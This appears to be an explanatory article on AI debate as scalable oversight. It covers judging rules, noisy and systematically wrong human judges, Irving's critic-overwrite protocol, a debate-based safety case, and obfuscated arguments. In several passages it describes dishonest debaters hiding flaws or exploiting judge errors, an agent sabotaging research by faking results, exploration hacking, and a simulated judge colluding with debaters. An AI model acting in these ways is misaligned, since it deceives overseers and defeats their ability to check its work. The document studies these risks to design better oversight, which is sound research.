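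There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If the listener asks one debater for any two supporting facts and accepts the claim when it gets them, it is wrong in ten combinations. It can cut this to four by requiring both facts to come from the first three or both to come from the last two. If both sides present one fact at the same time, the listener is wrong in at least five. It is wrong in only three under the best arrangement, in which one side presents a fact, the other replies, and the rule specifies which replies count against which facts. For example, only fact 2 defeats fact 1, while either fact 3 or fact 5 defeats fact 2.

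A reply's strength depends on what it answers, which seems odd when all five facts are equally important and independent. People may judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought a report on Wednesday's programmes would be a better reply than one on Thursday's.

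In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how well such rules can work when the right side has many more arguments available. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases, but the politician has time to check only four from each economist. Both economists can find four that support their side, so a politician who simply compares the evidence remains undecided.

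The politician can do better by asking for something unrelated to wages, such as countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit. Heckett and Conitzer turn this idea into a precise rule. An economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while one with 8 cases can do so in only 70. Before the debate, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. The politician also randomly chooses a winner in advance for every pair of marked sets.

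On average, the economist with more cases will have about 160 marked sets and the other will have 0.3. The economist with fewer cases usually has none and loses. If that economist has one, each of the other's marked sets has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly will. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that a rule of this kind picks the right economist more than 99.99% of the time.

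To find the winning set, an economist has to know which sets the opponent could present. If the economists don't know this, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible sets and favour whoever presents the higher-ranked one. Each economist then presents their highest-ranked set. The wrong side wins only if its best set outranks every set the right side could present, which happens with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%. Doubling the ratio of the right side's sets to the wrong side's roughly halves this error. Heckett and Conitzer prove that no rule can improve on that rate in general when debaters don't know each other's options, though the error can fall much faster when they do.

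These rules would be hard to use. In the wage example, the table of winners would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The judge also has to commit to the rule in advance and follow it even if the losing side's examples seem more convincing. If the debaters expect vivid examples to sway the judge, they will look for those, and the verdict will no longer show who had more to choose from.

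The low error rates also depend on the right side having more arguments. If one strong fact supports the right answer and twenty weak ones support the wrong answer, a rule that rewards having more arguments will usually favour the wrong side.

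## Judges whose answers vary at random

Two careful readers can disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw, and the same reader may answer differently a week later. This random noise averages out if enough people answer the same question. But people's time is expensive, so theorists have tried to work out how many human answers a debate needs, and whether honesty is still a debater's best strategy when any one of those answers may be wrong.

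### A computation that consults people

The standard model comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. In this model, a long computation, *M*, settles the question. *M* can query a human oracle as it runs, and each query counts as one step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle.

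*M* is assumed to give the right answer if people answer every query, but a computation with *T* steps may need up to *T* human answers. The debate is meant to reach the same result with far fewer. The debaters can query the oracle as often as they like, which represents their ability to predict what people would say, and only the judge's queries count as human effort.

To model disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each query as a question put to a randomly chosen person. Each answer is drawn independently, even when the question is repeated. If 75% of readers would call a study flawed, the oracle returns that answer with probability 0.75. The output of *M* is therefore also random. *M* must output yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.

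*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that models like this one define the correct answer by human judgements. The model therefore covers disagreement and carelessness, but not a mistake that most people share, which more sampling cannot remove.

### What debaters with unlimited computing power can settle

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about debates judged by a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one system gives it evidence to check, it can solve those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two debaters and polynomially many turns, it can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory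 and no limit on time.

For example, suppose a proposer states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The critic names that half, the proposer splits it again, and so on. After 100 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge has little to do, but the critic has to know which half is wrong. The best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2⁵⁰ steps here (roughly a quadrillion), and the number of steps doubles with every two binary digits added to the limit. The theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed part of an argument can be much harder than splitting the argument into parts, so a critic with realistic limits may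 lose to a liar.

The splitting method has another limitation that matters for noisy judges. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can use it to check a simulation only if the simulation is deterministic. If some steps depend on chance, two honest runs can reach different midpoints, and the critic can't show that either is false.

A single system with no opponent can also convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. The proof requires a precise mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem fails once the computation can consult an oracle. Debate still works in that case, which is one reason to have a second debater.

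*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one system is enough, without a second debater, if changing any small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. A judge can then spot-check a limited number of answers, because a dishonest system would have to falsify many of them to change the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi consider this robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes, and suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

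### The doubly-efficient protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol for debaters with limited computing power. It is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need little time. The honest debater does only slightly more work than running *M* would take, yet has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power.

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol works as it does for the running tally of a million bits, except that the proposer writes out the steps of *M*. Checking the disputed step takes at most one human answer, however long the computation is.

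One answer isn't enough when people disagree. If the proposer writes that a study is flawed and the next reader says it isn't, the proposer may still have been right about most readers. The version for a random oracle therefore has the proposer predict how people would answer:

1. The proposer states the probability that the next step comes out as yes, given the earlier steps it depends on. For one of the caffeine studies, this might be a 75% chance that a reader finds a clear flaw.
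2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.62 and 0.91 add up to 1.53, which gives 0.53.
3. If this number is no greater than the stated probability, the step comes out as yes. Since 0.53 is less than 0.75, the study counts as flawed and the proposer leaves it out.
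4. The critic can stop the debate here and dispute the stated probability. Otherwise, the debaters go on to the next step.
5. If the critic disputes a step, the judge puts that question to many people and compares the share who say yes with the stated probability. The critic wins if the gap is too large, and the proposer wins if it isn't.
6. If the critic never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

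The debaters draw the number jointly because a proposer who drew it alone could state every probability correctly and still choose whichever outcomes helped its case. When each debater picks a number, the combined result is uniformly random as long as one of them picks at random, whatever the other does. To keep the choices independent, the protocol asks a separate copy of each debater for its number.

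Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a proposer with the right answer can win with probability at least 3/5, and so can a critic facing a wrong answer. When the debaters play strategies that achieve this, *a* and *b* in the earlier payoff model are each at most 0.4. A correct answer then wins at least 20 percentage points more often than a wrong one, which gives the proposer a reason to be right.

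An honest debater may lose up to 40% of debates, mostly because *M* itself may give the wrong answer almost a third of the time. The protocol adds less than 7 percentage points. Repeating the debate makes the right side more likely to win overall. If it wins each debate with probability 0.6, it wins a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

The proposer, rather than the researcher, can write the plan for answering the caffeine question and argue for it step by step. *M* then consists of checking that argument and carrying out the plan, and the same protocol applies.

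However, somebody has to be able to write the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, notes that an AI system may solve a problem using shortcuts it learned in training, which could take far too long to spell out for people. Li and colleagues make a similar point about claims that split repeatedly into sub-claims. If each claim splits into 99 parts, four rounds of splitting produce about 96 million final parts. The judge may need to check only one, but the debaters still have to work through them all. Recursive protocols are designed to avoid this work, at the risk of letting a debater hide a flaw.

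### Why small misreports don't change the outcome

The judge can only estimate how people would answer, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. A dishonest proposer could exploit this tolerance by shifting every probability in its own favour by too little for the critic to prove, and thousands of these small shifts could add up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that *M* is *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how much the result can depend on small changes in the oracle. Let *O* be the true oracle and *O′* any other oracle. The condition is:

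|P(*M* outputs yes with *O*) - P(*M* outputs yes with *O′*)| < *K* × (largest difference between *O* and *O′* in the probability of yes on any question)

If *K* is 2 and no probability is off by more than 1 percentage point, the chance that *M* outputs yes changes by less than 2 points, even if *M* has a million steps.

A proposer who slightly distorts its reports is effectively running *M* with a slightly different oracle. The protocol sets its precision parameter *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. An honest critic will very probably catch any report off by 3/(4*d*) or more. Uncaught reports are therefore off by less than 1/*d*, and together they change the final probability by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. Since *M* outputs yes with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, a shift this small can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty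 is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't settle everything that a debater's choice of arguments conveys.

The size of *K* depends on how *M* combines people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast taking an average, which barely changes if a few answers change, with checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, where changing one answer reverses the result. The table gives approximate values of *K* for several ways of combining 1,001 independent answers to yes-or-no questions.

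| What *M* does with the answers | *K* |
|---|---|
| Returns the answer of one person picked at random | 1 |
| Takes a majority vote when 75% of people would say yes | 3.5 |
| Takes a majority vote when opinion is almost evenly split | 25 |
| Checks whether the number of yes answers is odd, when everyone would say no | 1,001 |

In the last case, giving each person a 0.1% chance of saying yes by mistake raises the probability of an odd total from 0 to 43%. A proposer could therefore reverse the result with misreports that nobody could detect in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a calculation is hardly meaningful, because ordinary errors in measuring opinion would ruin it. Li and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgement at every step but collapses if one piece of evidence changes.

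### Thresholds and sample counts

In a dispute, the judge collects 192 × *d*² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question. The critic wins if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(4*d*).

For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The number of answers is 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. At a minute per answer, one person working full time would need about 166 years. The number of answers grows with the square of *K*, so *K* = 2 requires about 80 million.

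Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work and didn't try to keep them small, so they aren't estimates of what a debate would need in practice. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, would make the judge's estimate equally reliable with a sixth as many answers. They also verified the main theorem with Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, for a slightly different protocol with different constants.

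The theorem's main contribution is that the number of answers the judge needs doesn't depend on the length of the computation. With *K* = 1, the judge needs 19.9 million answers whether *M* would consult people a billion times or a trillion times. If *M* would consult them only a thousand times, running it in full takes far fewer answers. Since the number of answers grows with *K*² and *M* makes at most *T* queries, the protocol can use fewer answers than a full run of *M* only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

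The proof needs so many answers mostly because it requires high precision. Estimating the true share to within 10 percentage points 98% of the time takes about 230 answers. For *K* = 1, the proof requires an estimate within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, with the same confidence.

The debaters need similar precision. Suppose 77% of people would call a study flawed and an honest proposer predicts 75%. The gap is 12 times the threshold, so the proposer will almost certainly lose if the critic objects. Applied literally, the rule would punish small prediction errors as severely as lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

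### How few judgements a debate needs

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the bits that a judge must read from the question and the debate together. For every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They get this result by having one debater write out the calculation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and the other point to a mistake in it.

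The judge in the running-tally debate reads close to the fewest bits possible. If the answer depends on all of a million bits, reading 19 isn't enough, because a judge who reads 19 bits one after another can reach at most 2¹⁹ different positions, or about half a million, across all possible outcomes. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs to read about 17.

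Most of these bits only give the position of the disputed step and involve no human judgement. The paper leaves open how human value judgements would affect the count.

The result assumes a judge who never misreads anything, but a rough calculation shows the effect of reading errors. Suppose the judge reads 20 bits giving the position of the disputed step and three more to check it, and misreads each with probability 1%. If the proposer is lying and the critic points to a real mistake, one misread bit in the position sends the judge to a different step, which may well be correct. The liar can therefore win up to 21% of the time. If the proposer is honest, every step is correct, so a wrong position does no harm. Only an error in the last three bits can make the honest proposer lose, which happens at most 3% of the time.

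The errors mostly help liars, but honesty still has an advantage of at least 76 percentage points. If the judge reads each bit three times and takes the majority answer, both error rates fall below 1%. A judge who had to read all million bits correctly would almost certainly make at least one mistake.

Human judgements are noisier than this, but repetition works for them too. If each person has a 30% chance of being wrong about the disputed step, an honest debater has a 70% chance of winning when one person judges. A majority vote of 11 people raises this to 92%, and a vote of 101 raises it to more than 99.99%. When people lean this clearly towards one answer on every question, the debaters could treat the majority's answer as the correct result of each step and use the simpler protocol, without stating probabilities. This would fail on questions where opinion is evenly split, because chance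 would decide who wins.

Asking more people about one step is different from checking more steps. Zhang and colleagues study a person who reviews a single AI system's work through a series of small checks and rejects the work as soon as one check fails. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If there are ten requirements, a bad schedule violates one of them, and the organiser gets each check wrong 5% of the time, the chances of passing every check are as follows.

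| Number of checks | Good schedule passes | Bad schedule passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 5 | 77% | 47% | 30 points |
| 11 | 57% | 19% | 38 points |
| 30 | 21% | 1% | 20 points |

The difference is the extra reward for producing a good schedule. It peaks at 11 checks and then shrinks, because the organiser mistakenly rejects more and more good schedules.

The organiser can do much better with a critic who knows where the conflict is. The organiser then makes only one check, and accepts a good schedule 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, a difference of 90 percentage points. But if the critic can't find the conflict and names a requirement at random, the difference is only 9 points, the same as for a single check without a critic.

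## Judges who are consistently wrong on some questions

Asking more people helps only if most of them would answer correctly. Otherwise, it makes the wrong verdict more likely. Suppose 70% of people would misjudge the step that decides a debate. A single judge would be right 30% of the time, a majority vote of 11 people about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people less than 0.01% of the time.

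*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error. The institute proposes testing whether it helps to pool people's answers, give confident people more weight or let people discuss a question first. These methods could work where a minority knows better and can persuade the rest. They can do little about a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the agenda, describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges.

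Consistent errors are especially harmful in debate because the verdict can depend on one disputed step. Suppose an honest proposer's argument has 100 steps, and people misjudge 1% of steps like these. If the errors are random, a critic who disputes any one step wins 1% of the time. If people instead misjudge the same steps every time, and each step independently has a 1% chance of being one of them, the argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A critic who knows which step it is wins every time. A dishonest proposer can also use consistent errors, by resting a false claim on a step that people wrongly accept.

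### Assuming a limited share of wrong answers

Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to limit this damage in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He points out that in the standard model, the long computation has to correct for people's mistakes, by repeating questions to average out noise and asking different questions to get around systematic errors. He thinks it is more realistic to start with a computation that works when people make no mistakes, or only random ones, and then look for a debate protocol that tolerates a limited number of systematic errors.

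His assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which ones:

P(people's answer to *x* is wrong) ≤ *ε*, for a question *x* drawn from a distribution *μ*

For example, if *μ* covers 10,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 0.1%, people are wrong on at most ten of them. The assumption doesn't cover errors when it is known which questions people get wrong. A developer who knows that people misjudge compound interest, for instance, can have a calculator answer those questions instead.

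### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Irving's protocol lets the critic mark a set of questions that makes up at most *ε* of *μ*. Whenever a marked question goes to the human oracle, the critic may replace the oracle's answer with any other.

Letting the critic mark questions and substitute answers protects against a false claim that seems true only because people misjudge some questions. Those questions make up at most *ε* of *μ*, so the critic can mark exactly those and substitute the right answers. But the critic can also mark other questions and substitute wrong answers, so a proposer with a true claim needs an argument that survives any set of changes of this size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win at equilibrium only with such an argument.

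Suppose again that *μ* covers 10,000 equally likely questions and the critic may rewrite ten answers. The proposer again claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and people judge each of the 99 papers separately. The table compares this argument with several others, counting support according to people's answers.

| Proposer's argument | Rewrites needed to defeat it | Survives ten rewrites? |
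|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim | 17 | Yes |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim | 1 | No |
| One proof with 20 steps, all of which must hold | 1 | No |
| Eleven proofs with no step in common | 11 | Yes |
| Eleven proofs that all rely on the same assumption | 1 | No |

If only 45 papers support the claim but people wrongly judge that ten others do too, they count 55. The critic marks those ten, restores the correct answers and wins.

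People's mistakes can also work against a true claim. If 66 papers really support it and people wrongly reject ten of them, 56 are left, and the critic can rewrite another ten to reduce the count to 46. The proposer is sure to win only if at least 70 papers support the claim. In general, a true argument is safe if it would survive errors on 2*ε* of the questions, half from people's mistakes and half from the critic's changes.

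The protocol therefore prevents false acceptances but causes more false rejections. When no robust argument supports the correct answer, both correct and wrong answers lose. In the earlier payoff model, *a* is then 0 and *b* is 1, so the verdict gives the proposer no reason to prefer the correct answer.

With limited computing power, the critic can mark only sets of questions that have an efficient description. For instance, it could mark every question about base rates, but perhaps not thousands of questions with nothing in common. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee is still possible in this case, though he is not confident.

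### A saved copy of the critic

The critic has to choose its marked questions before the debate. Otherwise, it could wait to see which answer decides the verdict and claim to have marked that question all along. But it can't list every question that might come up, so Irving instead uses a saved copy of the critic, an idea he takes from cross-examination, a version of debate that uses saved copies of debaters to check their consistency.

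1. The critic sees the question under debate, and the developer saves a copy of its state at that point.
2. To find out whether a question is marked, the developer asks the copy. The copy returns to its saved state after each question, so its answer can't depend on what it said before.
3. The developer draws questions from *μ* and checks that the copy marks no more than a fraction *ε* of them.
4. The debate begins. If it reaches a question that the copy marks, the critic may choose the answer.

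Both debaters can predict which questions the copy will mark, so the proposer can look for an argument that avoids them. The check in step 3 takes no human judgement, because the developer only needs to record whether the copy would mark each question. If *ε* is 0.1%, for example, the developer could try 100,000 questions. A copy that follows the rule would mark about 100, and one that marks questions at twice the allowed rate would mark about 200.

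The copy's job is difficult, though, because it must anticipate where a long debate may lead and decide in advance which answers are worth rewriting. Irving considered building up the set of marked questions as the debate narrows, but did not find a way to do it. The same question can come up in different branches of an argument, so the critic can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

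### Debaters choose the questions

A judge can be reliable on ordinary questions and unreliable in debates, because trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally answer from those debaters produce once they have learned to play well. The debaters may concentrate on strange questions that are very rare among the ones people normally answer.

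Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but training leads the debaters to draw half of their questions from that 1%. The judge is then wrong about half the time, even though people are still wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions.

The critic's power to rewrite answers doesn't solve this problem. If *ε* is 1% of ordinary questions, the critic can correct all the errors, but it can also falsify half of the answers in a typical debate, and few true arguments would survive that. If *ε* is instead 1% of the questions debaters ask, the critic can rewrite only 1% of the answers while people get 50% wrong, so false claims can win.

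A developer can see which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. Irving notes that the limit on human error remains an assumption in both cases. A limit measured on the debaters' questions may also become outdated as training changes what they ask.

The same concern arises when AI systems do safety research and people review it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the systems' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. In the protocol from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person checks a single system's work, each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. Because the system's answers can steer the next questions, this limit must hold after every possible conversation, not just on average.

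Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argued that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation in particular can produce predictable errors. A debater might therefore cause people to get a question wrong that they normally answer well.

A developer could discard any debate whose questions differ too much from ordinary ones. This would be safer, but it would leave the most novel problems unanswered, and people may need the most help with those.

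### Measuring *ε* and finding robust arguments

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments on the same post. He first asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving had wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to check against.

One of Irving's two partial solutions is to have a larger team of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, and compare their answers with ordinary ones. This also requires knowing *μ*, which he acknowledged is hard. If the experts overturn 30 of 1,000 answers, *ε* is probably at least about 3%, assuming the experts are right. It could be much higher, because the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the experts share.

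The other solution is to raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

Wei Dai's second objection was that hard questions may have no robust argument. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can work out for every program. The debate is about one program, and *μ* gives all programs equal weight. The critic can mark every program whose behaviour would help settle the question, since together these are a tiny fraction of all programs. The proposer can then win only by proving the answer without the oracle's help.

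This analogy assumes that the critic chooses what to mark after seeing the question, and Wei Dai asked whether that assumption was right. It is right for the version with a saved copy, which the developer makes after the critic has seen the question. Irving explained how to set *ε* in his reply but did not address this objection.

The example of the 99 papers has the same problem. If *μ* covers 100,000 questions instead of 10,000 and *ε* stays at 0.1%, the critic can rewrite 100 answers, enough to reject every paper. The proposer can then no longer win, even though its evidence is just as strong as before. Limiting *μ* to closely related questions would make the argument robust again, but people would then have to be reliable on that subject. This is a stronger assumption, because they could be wrong on less than 0.1% of all questions and still be wrong on 20% of those about statistics.

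### Counting errors within one computation

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this problem by measuring errors as a share of the answers that a particular computation uses. They call a computation *ε*-robust if changing up to a fraction *ε* of these answers never changes its result. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, those questions get their usual answers unless those answers are also among the changes.

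In one proof system for robust computations, a single AI system does the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a cryptographic hash, a short code that prevents it from changing the record later. The AI system then proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result, a step that requires no human judgement. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random and checks whether people would give the same answers.

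If more than a fraction *ε* of the recorded answers are false, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most (1 - *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is below 14%. For *ε* = 1%, the judge needs 200 human answers, whether the computation contains ten thousand questions or a billion. With 1,000 human answers, the chance of missing every false answer falls below 0.01%. The guarantee applies only to an AI system with limited computing power, because one with unlimited power could break the hash.

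These spot checks compare the record with what people would say, so they can't detect people's systematic errors. A robust computation can tolerate some of those errors, but they count toward the same limit as the AI system's misreported answers. If the result survives 2% wrong answers and people are wrong on 0.5%, the AI system can misreport at most another 1.5%. The judge would then need about 133 checks to enforce the 1.5% limit as reliably as before.

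Not every computation is robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for all computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

The redundancy that Chen, Kalai and Xi recommend helps with scattered mistakes. But a misconception that most people share will probably affect every version of a question, and ten rephrasings would then add ten wrong answers to the total. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises a related concern that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

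The judge in these proof systems knows the whole computation in advance and lacks only the time to carry it out. The AI system can't choose the computation, which limits its ability to steer the judge towards questions that people get wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

### A safety case built on debate

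Even a known limit on human error would not show that a debate-trained system is safe. Buhl and colleagues set out what else a developer would have to establish. In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in an offline datacentre, sends out something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the datacentre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

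1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. Near equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps this fraction small.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends on the judge. The developer must show that people's systematic error is limited and that the model simulating their verdicts adds little further error. Trial debates could provide evidence about people's errors. In mathematics, the developer can compare verdicts with known answers, though people may do worse in fields where nobody can check the answers. Elsewhere, the developer can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues' main worry about the simulated judge is that the model will deliberately misrepresent human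 judgement, possibly in collusion with the debaters.

To reduce consistent judge errors, the safety case limits the agent to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. This is expected to reduce moral and emotional bias but still leave some cognitive biases and faulty reasoning. The safety case also suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, as Irving's protocol does. UK AISI lists consistent judge errors as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, the protocol the safety case relies on.

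The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. The developer could keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed, and see whether the proposer's reward falls.

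Guarantees about exploration are useful only if the judge is reliable. Buhl and colleagues point out that with a bad reward function, more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better results. A debater that tries everything will also find the arguments that exploit the judge's systematic errors.

For the fourth claim, every remaining error is assumed to do as much harm as possible, because nobody can tell where the judge fails. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions in a run and 0.2% of them are bad. That is ten bad actions on average, so the developer would have to show that serious sabotage requires many more than ten.

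The developer would also test each finished paper in several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If the judge makes random errors and wrongly accepts a false paper 10% of the time, the paper passes five independent debates only once in 100,000 attempts. But if all five debates depend on the same question and people consistently get it wrong, the paper passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the safety case is not strong with current techniques. They don't yet know how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they have no evidence that small errors in the inputs would leave a debate's outcome unchanged.

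## Small errors in arguments with many steps

A judge's small errors do the most damage when an argument has many steps and a mistake in any one of them overturns the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human input and the absence of obfuscated arguments as separate requirements of their safety case, but unreliable input and obfuscated arguments make each other worse. A judge who is slightly unreliable about each step may be unable to tell a sound argument from one with a single hidden flaw.

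### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from winning through evasion or ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could still win with a long argument that contained a few wrong steps, without either debater knowing which steps were wrong.

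When a long argument reaches a conclusion that the honest debater knows is false, the debater can infer that there is a mistake somewhere, but can only say that each step has a small chance of containing it. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking one step is unlikely to show the judge which case it is, because the step will almost certainly be right even if the argument is unsound.

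Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one is false could use that ability to factor the number. A judge might see through this particular trick, because a mistake in the honest proof should be much easier to find than a factor.

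They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim *F*. Alice picks another statement, *A*, that seems equally likely to be true or false, and argues for both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, only the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, only the first is. Bob can't tell which is false without knowing whether *A* is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way with a new statement. After seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which exactly one is false.

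Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones that rely on small errors, so a judge can't tell them apart by length. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments, and less than half of each took about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was whether it was certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

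An honest debater may be unable to find the flaw because the argument doesn't follow the reasoning behind the debater's own belief. A physicist may know from experience which approach to a problem works, but a layperson needs every step spelled out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify only arguments that are short enough to check at random or that fail only if many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

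### One flawed step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold. In the flawed version, one step is wrong and the critic can't find it, so the judge checks a step at random. The judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and misses 2% of flawed ones. The chances that the judge flags something are:

sound argument: 2%

flawed argument: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.96%

If the proposer loses whenever the judge flags a step, a correct answer wins only 0.96 percentage points more often than a wrong one. The difference is small mainly because the random check misses the flaw 99 times out of 100. A perfect judge would raise the difference only to 1 point.

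The errors have a much larger effect on how many checks it takes to tell the two arguments apart. With a perfect judge, who never flags the sound argument, 299 random checks would find the flaw 95% of the time. If the judge errs 2% of the time, a developer who only counts flags needs about 2,800 checks to distinguish the arguments with 95% reliability.

If the errors are random, asking five people about every step and taking the majority answer works better. With 500 judgements, this method almost always finds the flaw, and it wrongly rejects the sound argument less than 1% of the time. But it requires judging the whole argument, which debate is supposed to avoid, and it fails if the errors are systematic.

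A critic who could find the flaw would solve most of this problem, because the judge would then check only that step and would reject the flawed argument 98% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

A debater who can't locate a flaw can still say how likely each step is to contain it, but the rewards have to favour accurate probabilities, and a plain win-or-lose verdict doesn't do that. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims but loses about 10.6 on the two false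 ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a whole protocol around estimates. Alice, the proposer, is the prover. Bob, the critic, is the estimator, and his only job is to give probabilities:

1. Alice states her answer. Bob estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that settle it.
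3. Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. His later estimates can depend on how the earlier sub-claims turn out.
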